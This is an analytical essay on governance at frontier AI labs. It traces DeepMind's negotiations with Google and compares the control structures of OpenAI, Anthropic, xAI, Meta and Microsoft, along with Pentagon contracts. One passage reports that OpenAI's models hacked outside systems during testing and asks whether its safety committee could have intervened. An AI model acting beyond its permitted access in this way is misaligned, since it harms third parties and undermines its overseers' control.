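The protection a nine-seat board offered DeepMind would have depended partly on who chose the three outsiders, because whoever did could influence every close vote. English law also normally lets a majority shareholder dismiss a company's directors. If Alphabet had kept all the shares and the usual rights, it could have started replacing the board soon after losing a vote. The nine seats would have protected DeepMind only if Alphabet had also given up some of its powers as a shareholder.

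In 2016 the talks produced a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points that lawyers later turn into a contract. Pichai, who by then ran Google but not yet Alphabet, objected that AI was central to Google. The search business could do without the other Alphabet companies' work, such as driverless cars, but Pichai believed it needed AI.

Hassabis told Fortune in 2026 that Google DeepMind was "like the nuclear power plant that's plugged into the rest" of Google. Few companies would let a board they did not control run something so central to their business. This put DeepMind in an awkward position. Hassabis had told Page that the lab might become Google's most important purchase, and each success that made this look more likely gave Google less reason to give up control.

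DeepMind's leaders also planned for the lab to leave Google. They wanted to raise $5 billion, of which Hoffman pledged $1 billion. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of £477 million in 2019, or roughly $600 million, so $5 billion would have covered losses of that size for about eight years. But the lab earned most of its revenue from other parts of Alphabet and would probably have lost that revenue by leaving. It would also have had to buy computing power. The money might have lasted until ChatGPT appeared, but it would not have paid for much of the competition that followed.

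### The global interest company

In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders told their staff about a more moderate plan, under which the lab would become a "global interest company". Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the law would require such a company to consider everyone affected by its decisions. Its charter would commit it to developing AGI ethically and safely, and it could spend a large part of its income on scientific and social projects.

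It would have been a company limited by guarantee, a form that many British charities use. Instead of shareholders, such a company has members, who each promise to pay a small sum if it fails and who usually elect its directors. The Wall Street Journal was probably referring to this structure when it reported that the founders had sought a legal form used by non-profit groups. According to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, which reproduces part of the report, the founders reasoned that no single company should control such powerful AI.

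This would have solved the problem of residual control by moving that control from Google to DeepMind's directors. The company would have had no shares for Google to own, so Google would have needed a contract to use DeepMind's research in its products. DeepMind's directors would have decided whatever the contract left open, and Google, rather than DeepMind, would have had to rely on a promise.

The design did less to settle who would control DeepMind's directors. If Hassabis and his colleagues had chosen the members, and the members had then elected Hassabis and his colleagues, the founders would have answered to almost nobody. A duty to consider everyone affected is also hard to enforce, because directors can consider an objection and then ignore it. Three months after DeepMind's leaders announced the plan to staff, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they feared Hassabis could create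 an AGI dictatorship. A global interest company would have freed DeepMind from Google but done little to ease that fear.

A second term sheet, in 2018, would have given DeepMind $15 billion over ten years. That was $1.5 billion a year, more than twice what the lab lost in 2019. But Google was on track to spend $190 billion in 2026, and the ten-year budget would have paid for only about four weeks of that. An independent DeepMind would have needed a new deal within a few years, and Google would have been the obvious company to ask. A fixed budget protects a lab from its funder only while it is large enough for the work, and the cost of frontier AI probably grew faster than any of the negotiators had planned for.

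### How the talks ended

The second term sheet never became a contract. Mallaby told Axios that lawyers and bankers had worked on DeepMind's independence for three years. In late April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. The following month, the Journal reported that Google had called off the talks.

Hassabis also told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how people used it. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an article in The Verge, identifies the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored various structures within Alphabet over the years and still had operational autonomy.

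Executives on an oversight board understand the products, can see confidential work and, unlike most outside advisers, can stop a project. But they also run the business that gains from the project. The 2015 plan would have given outsiders the deciding votes whenever DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, whereas the 2021 arrangement let Google's managers settle such a disagreement among themselves.

DeepMind had a good deal of autonomy in its research. Hassabis told Fortune that Google gave it the resources and time to attempt deep scientific problems, and that AlphaFold was the best example. But Google could grant this autonomy for years without giving up any control, so it was not the guarantee the founders wanted for a time when Google's interests conflicted with theirs.

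### What each side could threaten

Google's main advantage was that it could wait. It already owned DeepMind, and the researchers kept working while the lawyers negotiated. If the talks failed, Google would still own the company, and the founders would have to accept that or leave.

Leaving Google to start a new lab would have been hard. Google owned DeepMind's intellectual property, so the founders could not have taken its code, patents or trained models. Their colleagues' contracts had notice periods, and contracts at many British firms also limit joining or starting a competitor. Even if a group had resigned together, its members might have arrived at the new lab over many months. They would then have had to rebuild their systems while competing with Google, which still had the originals.

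They would also have needed compute. Only a few companies could supply enough, and each had its own interests. OpenAI later got its computers from Microsoft, and Musk came to believe that Microsoft effectively controlled OpenAI. By 2023 even Google was short of chips. Hassabis told Fortune that the company "didn't have enough compute to have two frontier projects under one house", which was one reason for merging DeepMind with Google Brain. If DeepMind had become a separate company with a claim on Google's chips, it would have been a second frontier project, and Google would have had to choose between training its own models and keeping its promise to supply DeepMind.

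DeepMind's bargaining strength was its researchers. Very few people could do their work, and if the best of them had left together, Google would have kept the code but lost many of the people able to improve it. A public break would also have hurt Google's reputation, because newspapers would have reported that the scientists who understood AI best did not trust the company to control it. Other researchers might then have turned down Google's job offers.

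Carrying out either threat would have damaged the founders' own project. Hassabis had accepted a lower price in 2014 to get Google's computers, and Google could reasonably guess that he would not give them up over a dispute about a board, which made a threat to resign less credible. The founders also separated when Suleyman left DeepMind in 2019 for a policy job at its parent company.

The staff could have made the threat more convincing by acting as a group, but that is hard to organise when each researcher has a good salary and a different opinion. Some tried in May 2026, when London employees launched a campaign for union recognition, the first formal attempt at a frontier lab, according to Nolan. They hoped to regain some influence after Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation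 service. In those talks, the two sides soon disagreed about which staff the union would represent.

### Two outside panels

While the founders negotiated over ownership, DeepMind and Google tried having two panels of outsiders examine their work, but neither lasted three years.

DeepMind set up the first oversight panel in 2016 for its health division, which had built Streams, an app that warned hospital doctors about patients with kidney injuries. The division needed public trust because the Royal Free, a London hospital group, had given it access to 1.6 million patients' records. In 2017 the British data protection regulator ruled that the hospital group had broken the law. The panel's members were well-known figures from medicine, politics and technology, and published their findings every year.

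In November 2018 Google announced that the Streams team would move to a new division, Google Health. The panel existed to review DeepMind Health, so it closed when the team moved, without Google having to dismiss any reviewers or dispute their findings. A parent company can end any panel attached to one unit by reorganising that unit. A panel responsible for overseeing the patient data, whichever division held it, would have been more durable.

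The other panel was Google's outside ethics council, which Suleyman says took two years to arrange. He told 80,000 Hours that its nine independent members could not legally block a technology and depended on what the company chose to show them. He still thought it was a significant step.

The council lasted about a week in the spring of 2019. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Critics inside and outside Google objected to her past remarks about gay and transgender people, and campaigners pressed the other members to resign. Several did, by Suleyman's account, and Google gave up on the council. He called the episode "a complete travesty".

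His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that frontier labs employ people whose politics and education are unusual, so a council that represented the wider public would have to include people whose views many of those employees find offensive. Suleyman agreed, citing how many Americans want abortion banned or oppose gay marriage. He also accepted Wiblin's point that the differences would be wider still across the whole world. Google's critics could reply that nobody had elected James to represent anyone, since Google picked every member. If an outside institution had appointed the members, staff might still have been angry, but they would have had less reason to treat her seat as Google's endorsement.

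Because the council only gave advice, Google could also close it without any practical loss. If the law or a contract had required the council's approval before Google could release a product, Google would have had to replace the members who resigned.

Suleyman blames this failure for the end of the global interest company, but it probably gave Alphabet's already reluctant leaders another reason to refuse. He said they "basically just got cold feet" because they expected the same thing to happen to DeepMind's board. They may well have worried about this, since both plans gave seats to outsiders who might resign or attract protests. But Pichai had raised a more basic objection about three years earlier, and choosing less controversial outsiders would not have answered it. The talks also continued for two years after the council failed. Suleyman had worked hard on both plans, so it would be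 natural for him to connect them.

He was not hopeful about the alternatives either. Academics could test models, but many take jobs at commercial labs and might carry one company's secrets to another. He preferred the security consultants whom companies already pay to attack their computer systems. Those firms lose business if they leak secrets, but they can say publicly whether a client meets a standard. For years DeepMind had also let Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk, visit almost every week. Suleyman admired Ord but did not consider the visits "a practical oversight mechanism".

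### Hassabis turns to personal influence

Hassabis came out of the negotiations believing that safety "isn't about governance structures", Mallaby reports in the Colossus excerpt. He would instead rely on his own influence inside Google.

This was a reasonable conclusion from his experience. The safety board had helped to produce a competitor, and years of legal work had produced two term sheets and no contract. The head of a lab also makes many decisions that never reach a board, such as how many people work on safety or whether an experiment needs another month. Giving up on independence gave Hassabis influence over a much larger share of Google's AI. After the 2023 merger he ran nearly all of the company's frontier research, whereas as head of an independent DeepMind he would have had no say over what Google Brain built.

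But an influential insider can lose an argument, change his mind or leave, and outsiders can't know which disagreements he won. The promise about military use is one of the few cases where outsiders can compare what the founders wanted with what happened.

In 2024 DeepMind employees wrote to their leaders about reports that Google's cloud business served armed forces and weapons manufacturers. They asked the lab to investigate, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to create a governance body that would prevent such access in future. Three months later Google had done none of this, according to four people who spoke to TIME. The governance body they wanted was roughly the kind of structure that Hassabis had decided was irrelevant.

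Google had also publicly pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, which angered many engineers, Nolan reports. Hassabis was one of two executives who signed the blog post announcing Google's new principles, and the Pentagon contract followed in 2026.

Hassabis may have argued against the change and lost, or he may have decided, as the blog post argued, that democracies needed the best AI for their defence. That would be an understandable change of mind, since 2025 was a more dangerous time than 2014. Either way, the condition he had helped to set did not last. A binding agreement would have been useful in both cases, because Google would have had to persuade someone other than its own executives before dropping the promise. Sutskever and Brockman had made a similar point about Musk when they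 said his good intentions might not survive his having control.

### After August 2026

Hassabis then lost operational control of the lab in the August 2026 reorganisation. His influence had rested partly on running the lab, so the reorganisation is a second test of his approach.

The change was less sudden than it looked. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said he had been handing responsibility for Gemini to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year and that nobody forced him out. He had struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive instead of a visionary scientist. This fits Hassabis's memo to staff, in which he wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while".

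Some employees gave a different account. One engineer told Nolan that the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. Another had never seen him walk around the Gemini area of the office, where Brin was a constant presence. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited California. These accounts can all be true. Hassabis may have delegated management because it bored him, and Google may have taken it over because it wanted faster products. His influence over daily decisions could have shrunk without Google pushing him out.

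As chair, Hassabis advises Kavukcuoglu's team and, according to memos from Pichai and Hassabis, works with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". Neither memo mentions a power to delay or block a model. In an ordinary company, a chair leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive, but Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, so Hassabis's title does not seem to give him that power over Kavukcuoglu. If Hassabis thinks a future Gemini model is too dangerous to release, he can tell Pichai, but Pichai can disagree.

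Hassabis's reputation may still count for a good deal. He is a Nobel laureate whom governments listen to, and his resignation over safety would embarrass Google. But he had that leverage before, and it did not win DeepMind its independence. He can also use it only once. Kavukcuoglu will not inherit Hassabis's reputation, whereas he would have inherited a board seat or a contractual veto.

Three weeks before he stepped aside, Hassabis proposed another kind of governance structure, an American standards body, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that he wants a board with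 a majority of independent members and seats for industry, government and open-source developers.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that safety isn't about governance structures, unless he meant only structures inside a company. That reading would fit his record. Google could close its ethics council, reorganise DeepMind Health and abandon a term sheet because it owned the lab. It would not own the standards body, and it could not opt out of the tests once they were compulsory. The proposed board would also be more independent than the one offered in 2015, which would have given outsiders three of nine seats. But it would still depend on the labs for most of its money, as DeepMind depended on Google.

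Hassabis's new job may help him bring this about. He had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs, and Axios reported that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026. As chair, he has more time for this work than he did while also trying to ship Gemini. But when other labs' leaders ask whether Google would slow down if they did, he would have to ask Pichai, because he can no longer answer for the lab he founded.

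## How DeepMind's structure compares with other developers

Altman or Amodei could give other labs a firmer answer than Hassabis can, because neither of their companies has a corporate parent. They still depend on boards, investors and cloud suppliers, and each of their companies has given some power to a body that is supposed to put the public before profit. DeepMind sought something similar through Project Mario but did not get it. The table compares DeepMind with five other developers as of late 2026.

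| Developer | Legal form | Who can remove its head | Who pays for compute | How close research is to products | Who can stop a release on safety grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Google, which the listed company Alphabet owns | Pichai | Google | Very close: the lab also runs the Gemini app | Google's executives |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | Its board, whose directors the foundation appoints | Investors, lenders and customers | Very close: ChatGPT is a main source of income | A committee of the foundation's board, as well as executives |
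| Anthropic | Listed public benefit corporation | Its board, on which a trust fills three of seven seats outright | Investors, suppliers and customers | Very close: it lives on sales of Claude | Executives and the board; the trust only indirectly |
| Meta | Division of a listed company | Zuckerberg | Meta, largely from advertising | Close: the models serve Meta's apps | Meta's executives, and finally Zuckerberg |
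| xAI | Part of SpaceX | In practice, only Musk | SpaceX and its investors | Close: it makes the chatbot Grok | Musk |
| Microsoft AI | Division of a listed company | Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Close: it supplies Microsoft's Copilot assistant | Microsoft's executives |

### Who has the votes

When a larger company owns an AI lab, control of the lab depends on who controls the company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, through special shares that carry ten votes per share. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta through similar shares, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI.

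Microsoft is different because each share has one vote and no founder has a majority. The investment funds that own much of the company could vote out its directors, and the directors could dismiss Nadella, to whom Suleyman reports. Microsoft is therefore the most answerable of the six to ordinary shareholders, but this doesn't make it answerable to the public, because a pension fund is more likely to complain about a falling share price than about a risky model.

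A company can also give up a legal form that was meant to protect the public. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation. By May 2024, when he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, xAI had dropped that status.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In 2019 it set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors.

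On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. The board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Six years earlier Sutskever and Brockman had told Altman and Musk that they could not fully trust Altman's judgement, but this time Brockman sided with Altman and resigned.

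Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had invested billions of dollars in it, but had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within five days of the vote Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

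Nobody seriously disputed that OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but they had to reinstate him because the staff could leave for Microsoft. Microsoft had chips, money and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so a team that moved there could have continued much of the same work. DeepMind's founders had no comparable alternative when they negotiated with Google.

The dispute is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. The directors also explained very little at the time, which made it easy for employees to think the worst of them. A board that blocked a dangerous model and explained why might keep more of its staff, but it would still have to persuade people whose shares would lose value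 if the company fell behind.

Google had far less trouble when it changed who ran DeepMind in August 2026. Hassabis agreed to the move, so it was not a dismissal. Many employees disliked the change but could do nothing about it. A corporate parent can replace the head of a lab more reliably than OpenAI's nonprofit could. That power would make the public safer if the parent wanted a more cautious head, but Pichai wanted faster progress.

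### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

The failed dismissal set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would have lost control of the business. It backed down in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In October 2025, the attorneys general let OpenAI go ahead with a different plan.

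The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The restructuring also removed the limit on investors' returns. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, received a stake of about 27%, worth $135 billion, according to The Decoder. The foundation received about 26%, and employees and other investors received the rest.

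The foundation kept more power than OpenAI had first proposed:

- It alone appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, describes its right to do so as non-exclusive.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new model.
- When the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. This condition appears in the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025).
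- The company must give it access to models, tools and employees, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Directors of most public benefit corporations can defend almost any decision as a reasonable balance between profit and purpose. OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule and cannot use that defense for decisions about safety. They could still persuade themselves that the mission requires a quick release, perhaps because a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead.

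OpenAI also made these commitments to public officials, whereas DeepMind's founders had only promises from Google, their employer. If OpenAI breaks its agreement, a state attorney general can take it to court. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The OpenAI Foundation's weakness is that the people who are supposed to check the company also run it. Transformer noted in 2025 that the foundation's board and the company's were virtually identical. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was the only director who sat on just the foundation's board. Delaware required at least one more such director within a year, but the other directors could easily outvote two people. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, has since joined the foundation's board. That should at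 least make it harder for the company to mislead the foundation about technical risks.

The foundation also has a financial reason to avoid conflict. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the same share price that valued Microsoft's at $135 billion. If it stopped an important release, its shares would probably lose value, leaving it less to spend on its charitable work.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors tried to impose their judgement by firing the chief executive, Sam Altman. But Altman was reinstated within days, which makes Weissman's conclusion more plausible, since directors who remember this may hesitate to try again.

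In the summer, nine months after OpenAI's restructuring, its models began hacking outside systems. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this the "most significant test yet" of the safety arrangements. A right to stop releases is not much use against a model that does harm while its developer is still testing it. The coalition reads the committee's authority more broadly, as an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety. On that reading, the committee could also have stopped the tests if someone had told it about them in time.

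### Safe Superintelligence tries to do without products

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that it would have no release dates to meet or customers to please. Of the later labs, it came closest to the secluded research centre Hassabis had imagined.

By April 2025 the company had raised about $3 billion, and investors valued it at $32 billion. Alphabet was one of those investors, and Google supplied the company's chips. Meta tried to buy the company that year. Sutskever refused, but his co-founder Daniel Gross, then the chief executive, left for Meta, and Sutskever replaced him.

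In November 2025 the company still had no product, and Sutskever sounded less sure that it should wait. He told Patel that it might release something earlier if superintelligence took a long time, and that people would understand powerful AI better if they could see it. Avoiding products had removed one source of pressure, but investors would eventually want a return. The company's $3 billion was about 2% of what Anthropic had raised by October 2026. A lab that sells nothing can stay small and unhurried or keep up with the frontier, but it would need an extremely patient backer to do both.

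### Anthropic's trust and its seven directors

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep the company to its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust holds a single share that earns nothing and has no expiry date. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors.

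That majority is less secure than it sounds. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the board has seven seats. The trust fills three by itself, and shareholders fill another three, with the seven co-founders holding 50.1% of the shareholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

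If the trustees wanted to replace Amodei as chief executive, their three directors would need a fourth vote. Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, both sit on the board and would be unlikely to provide it. The decision would probably rest with the seventh director, whom the founders had found acceptable. If that director sided with Amodei, the trustees could replace their own three directors but would still have only three votes.

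The trust cannot stop a model either. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic told investors the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and choose directors who take safety seriously. On paper, OpenAI's foundation has more power over a dangerous release, but Anthropic's trustees face less financial temptation because neither they nor the trust gains when the share price rises.

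There is also a question of expertise. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees in office in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve;
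- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

One of the five seats on Anthropic's trust was empty. The four members are distinguished and have little reason to do Anthropic favours, but none made their name in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. He also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

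The founders' power comes from another special share, which they hold jointly. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, it carries 50.1% of the votes, however many new shares Anthropic issues. By Lichtenberg's figures, the founders own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of that, so they could end up with about 2% of the value and still have half the votes.

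That control could protect reckless decisions from impatient investors as easily as cautious ones. Sutskever and Brockman's objection to Musk in 2017, that good intentions may not last, also applies here. Anthropic has divided control among seven people, which is better than leaving it with one, but they founded the company together and will often agree.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion, in the listing that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). It also sold shares privately and expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales.

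Anthropic's new shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and the company warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. So the listing should not expose Anthropic to the kind of takeover that happened at Twitter in 2022. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk unfit to run it, his offer was so high that their duty to shareholders required them to accept. Directors of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic may weigh things besides the price, and Anthropic's founders could also vote against a sale.

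Investors without votes can still sell their shares. Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock, and a long fall in the price would make it harder to keep them or raise more money. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because the company must balance their interests against its mission. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told Ortutay that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. Other listed public benefit corporations, such as the glasses company Warby Parker, are much smaller than Anthropic, so they offer little guidance.

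Anthropic's filing for investors also suggests how it might behave. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the company would not slow down at the frontier unless the whole industry did, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can take over the work of improving AI. He thinks the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has a motive to sound like a normal business, so Anthropic's private view could be more cautious, but its new shareholders invested on the basis of its public view.

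The listing makes Anthropic more accountable in two ways. A listed company must publish its accounts and main risks, and Gadinis thinks the resulting questions could be as powerful as anything in its corporate structure. The listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue. Delaware law lets them sue a public benefit corporation that fails to balance its duties, but at a private company they need 2% of the shares, which would cost about $26 billion at Anthropic's size. At a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. Courts still give directors a lot of latitude in such cases, and people who own no shares cannot sue under this law, even if a model badly harms them.

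OpenAI has taken longer. It submitted a confidential draft of its own filing in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September Altman ruled out listing that year, giving safety and alignment as his reasons (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). A listing would not by itself end the foundation's right to appoint directors, which does not depend on owning most of the shares. But it would put a daily price on the foundation's stake, so everyone could see how much a decision to hold back a model had cost it.

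### The Pentagon asks for "any lawful" use

Military contracts are a second test, because several of these companies faced much the same choice within a few months. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Nolan reports that in April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements.

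Anthropic refused to lift its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, although it was already selling to the American military and had no general objection to such work. In late February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally gives to firms it suspects of serving a foreign adversary, and ordered the military to stop using its products. Anthropic sued. On 27 August a court found that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The dispute evidently did not ruin Anthropic, which listed at $1.3 trillion that November, but nobody could have been sure of that when Google signed in April.

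More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called the restrictions in the contract "meaningless weasel words" and said he was "incredibly ashamed". Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the lab's safety team, argued against the deal internally for months and tried to get Jeff Dean's support. Turner resigned in June, and Google kept the contract.

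Staff pressure had defeated OpenAI's board in five days, but it failed at Alphabet. At OpenAI, more than nine in ten employees signed the letter, and all of them had an offer from Microsoft. The 580 who signed at Alphabet were roughly 0.3% of its approximately 190,000 employees. The signatures from DeepMind mattered more than that figure suggests, because its researchers are hard to replace, but most of Google's business would have carried on without them. Employees in one unit of a very large company have less power to threaten its leaders than they would have in a company of their own.

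The London staff who sought union recognition in May were trying to make up for this. After the August reorganisation, some feared that managers in California would be less willing to negotiate. Even if the staff win recognition, they may not get what they most want. When British law compels an employer to recognise a union, the two sides must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but Google would not have to bargain over which customers it serves. A recognised union could still make it easier for employees to act together and safer to speak up.

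Independence does not guarantee that a lab will keep its principles. OpenAI is independent and has a foundation with a public mission, yet it signed. The foundation's special powers concern safety and security, and do not obviously cover decisions about which customers may use a model already on sale. Anthropic's trust does not explain the company's refusal, because management decides on contracts. Amodei and the other founders refused, and they had enough control to uphold that decision. In the same week, they dropped the company's promise to pause development.

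Independence allowed Anthropic to refuse, but it doesn't make a lab likely to refuse. An independent DeepMind might also have signed, since Hassabis had put his name to the post announcing Google's new principles, but outsiders would then have known whose decision it was.

The people who signed also have a case, because an elected government is responsible for defence and can reasonably object when a private company decides which lawful operations its software may support. Anthropic's critics could say that seven founders with half the votes had no mandate to overrule the Pentagon. Its defenders can answer that any supplier may decline to sell something, and that the law on autonomous weapons and surveillance has not caught up with what AI can do. Both arguments apply equally to the other companies, including Google, whose executives had no more of a mandate to agree than Anthropic's founders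 had to refuse.

### One rich parent or several backers

Google's money has spared DeepMind from fundraising. Axios reported that Google was using less debt than its main competitors to pay for its AI expansion, and that its cash let DeepMind's scientists do research without worrying much about revenue. When asked at Davos whether he felt pressure to make money from things like advertising, Hassabis said he did not have to make "knee-jerk decisions". OpenAI, which expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, was already testing ads.

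In exchange, Google can overrule DeepMind on anything. It can tell the lab to build a coding agent, sell its models to the Pentagon and give its chips to a competitor. A large parent also has more to lose from a dispute with the government. The Pentagon contract is a very small part of Google's income, so Google could have done without it. But if the Pentagon had labelled Google a supply-chain risk, the damage could have spread to its cloud business, which has nothing to do with DeepMind.

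Anthropic's backers cannot give it orders. Google and Amazon own non-voting shares, and Anthropic can use competition among its several large suppliers to bargain with them. But it still depends on its backers for money and computing equipment. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing. Google bought about $10 billion worth, has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more if certain conditions are met, and supplies many of Anthropic's chips. DeepMind's parent is therefore an owner, supplier and potential funder of one of DeepMind's two main rivals. If chips ran short, Google would have to decide whether DeepMind or Anthropic should get fewer than it needed.

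Long contracts limit an independent lab as well. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing. The money from the listing would cover little more than a quarter of that. Anthropic had another $131 billion in hand, but it needs continued sales to pay the rest, and customers may leave if its models fall behind.

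Suppose each lab's scientists asked for a six-month delay to test a worrying model. DeepMind could afford to wait, but Kavukcuoglu would need Pichai's agreement. Anthropic's founders could agree among themselves, but they would have to keep paying for data centres while competitors took their customers. OpenAI has a committee with the legal power to insist on the delay, but it has similar bills, and its staff has overruled its board once before. At Meta and xAI, the scientists would have to convince one man at each company. Microsoft's scientists would have to convince Nadella, who might find it easiest to agree because he could buy models from OpenAI in the meantime.

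## Whether a single project could be built and kept accountable

If there were only one frontier lab, its scientists could ask for a six-month delay without the lab losing customers to competitors, but somebody would still have to approve it. The table shows who that might be in four designs: an American programme like the Manhattan Project, a CERN-like laboratory shared by several states, an international organisation modelled on the satellite operator Intelsat, and a single company in which anyone in the world could invest.

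| Design | Who would own it | Who would vote | What private labs could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| American programme | Not specified | Not specified | Take government contracts |
| CERN for AI | Member states | Member states, with one vote each if it copied CERN | Compete with it, unless governments banned them |
| Intelsat for AGI | Mostly member states | Member states, with 52% for the United States | Take contracts; train very large models only with permission |
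| One open company | Shareholders around the world | Shareholders, some with many more votes than others | Sell themselves to it, or compete without government favour |

### An American programme without a named owner

In November 2024 all twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, approved a list of recommendations headed by a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Under the plan in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), Congress would provide the money, and the executive branch could sign broad multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give the project a "DX" rating, which puts its orders ahead of almost all others.

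The commissioners did not say who would own the AGI, who would decide how to use it, or whether the companies would have to merge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each take a contract and go on competing. The programme might therefore produce a faster race between several labs, with the government paying for it.

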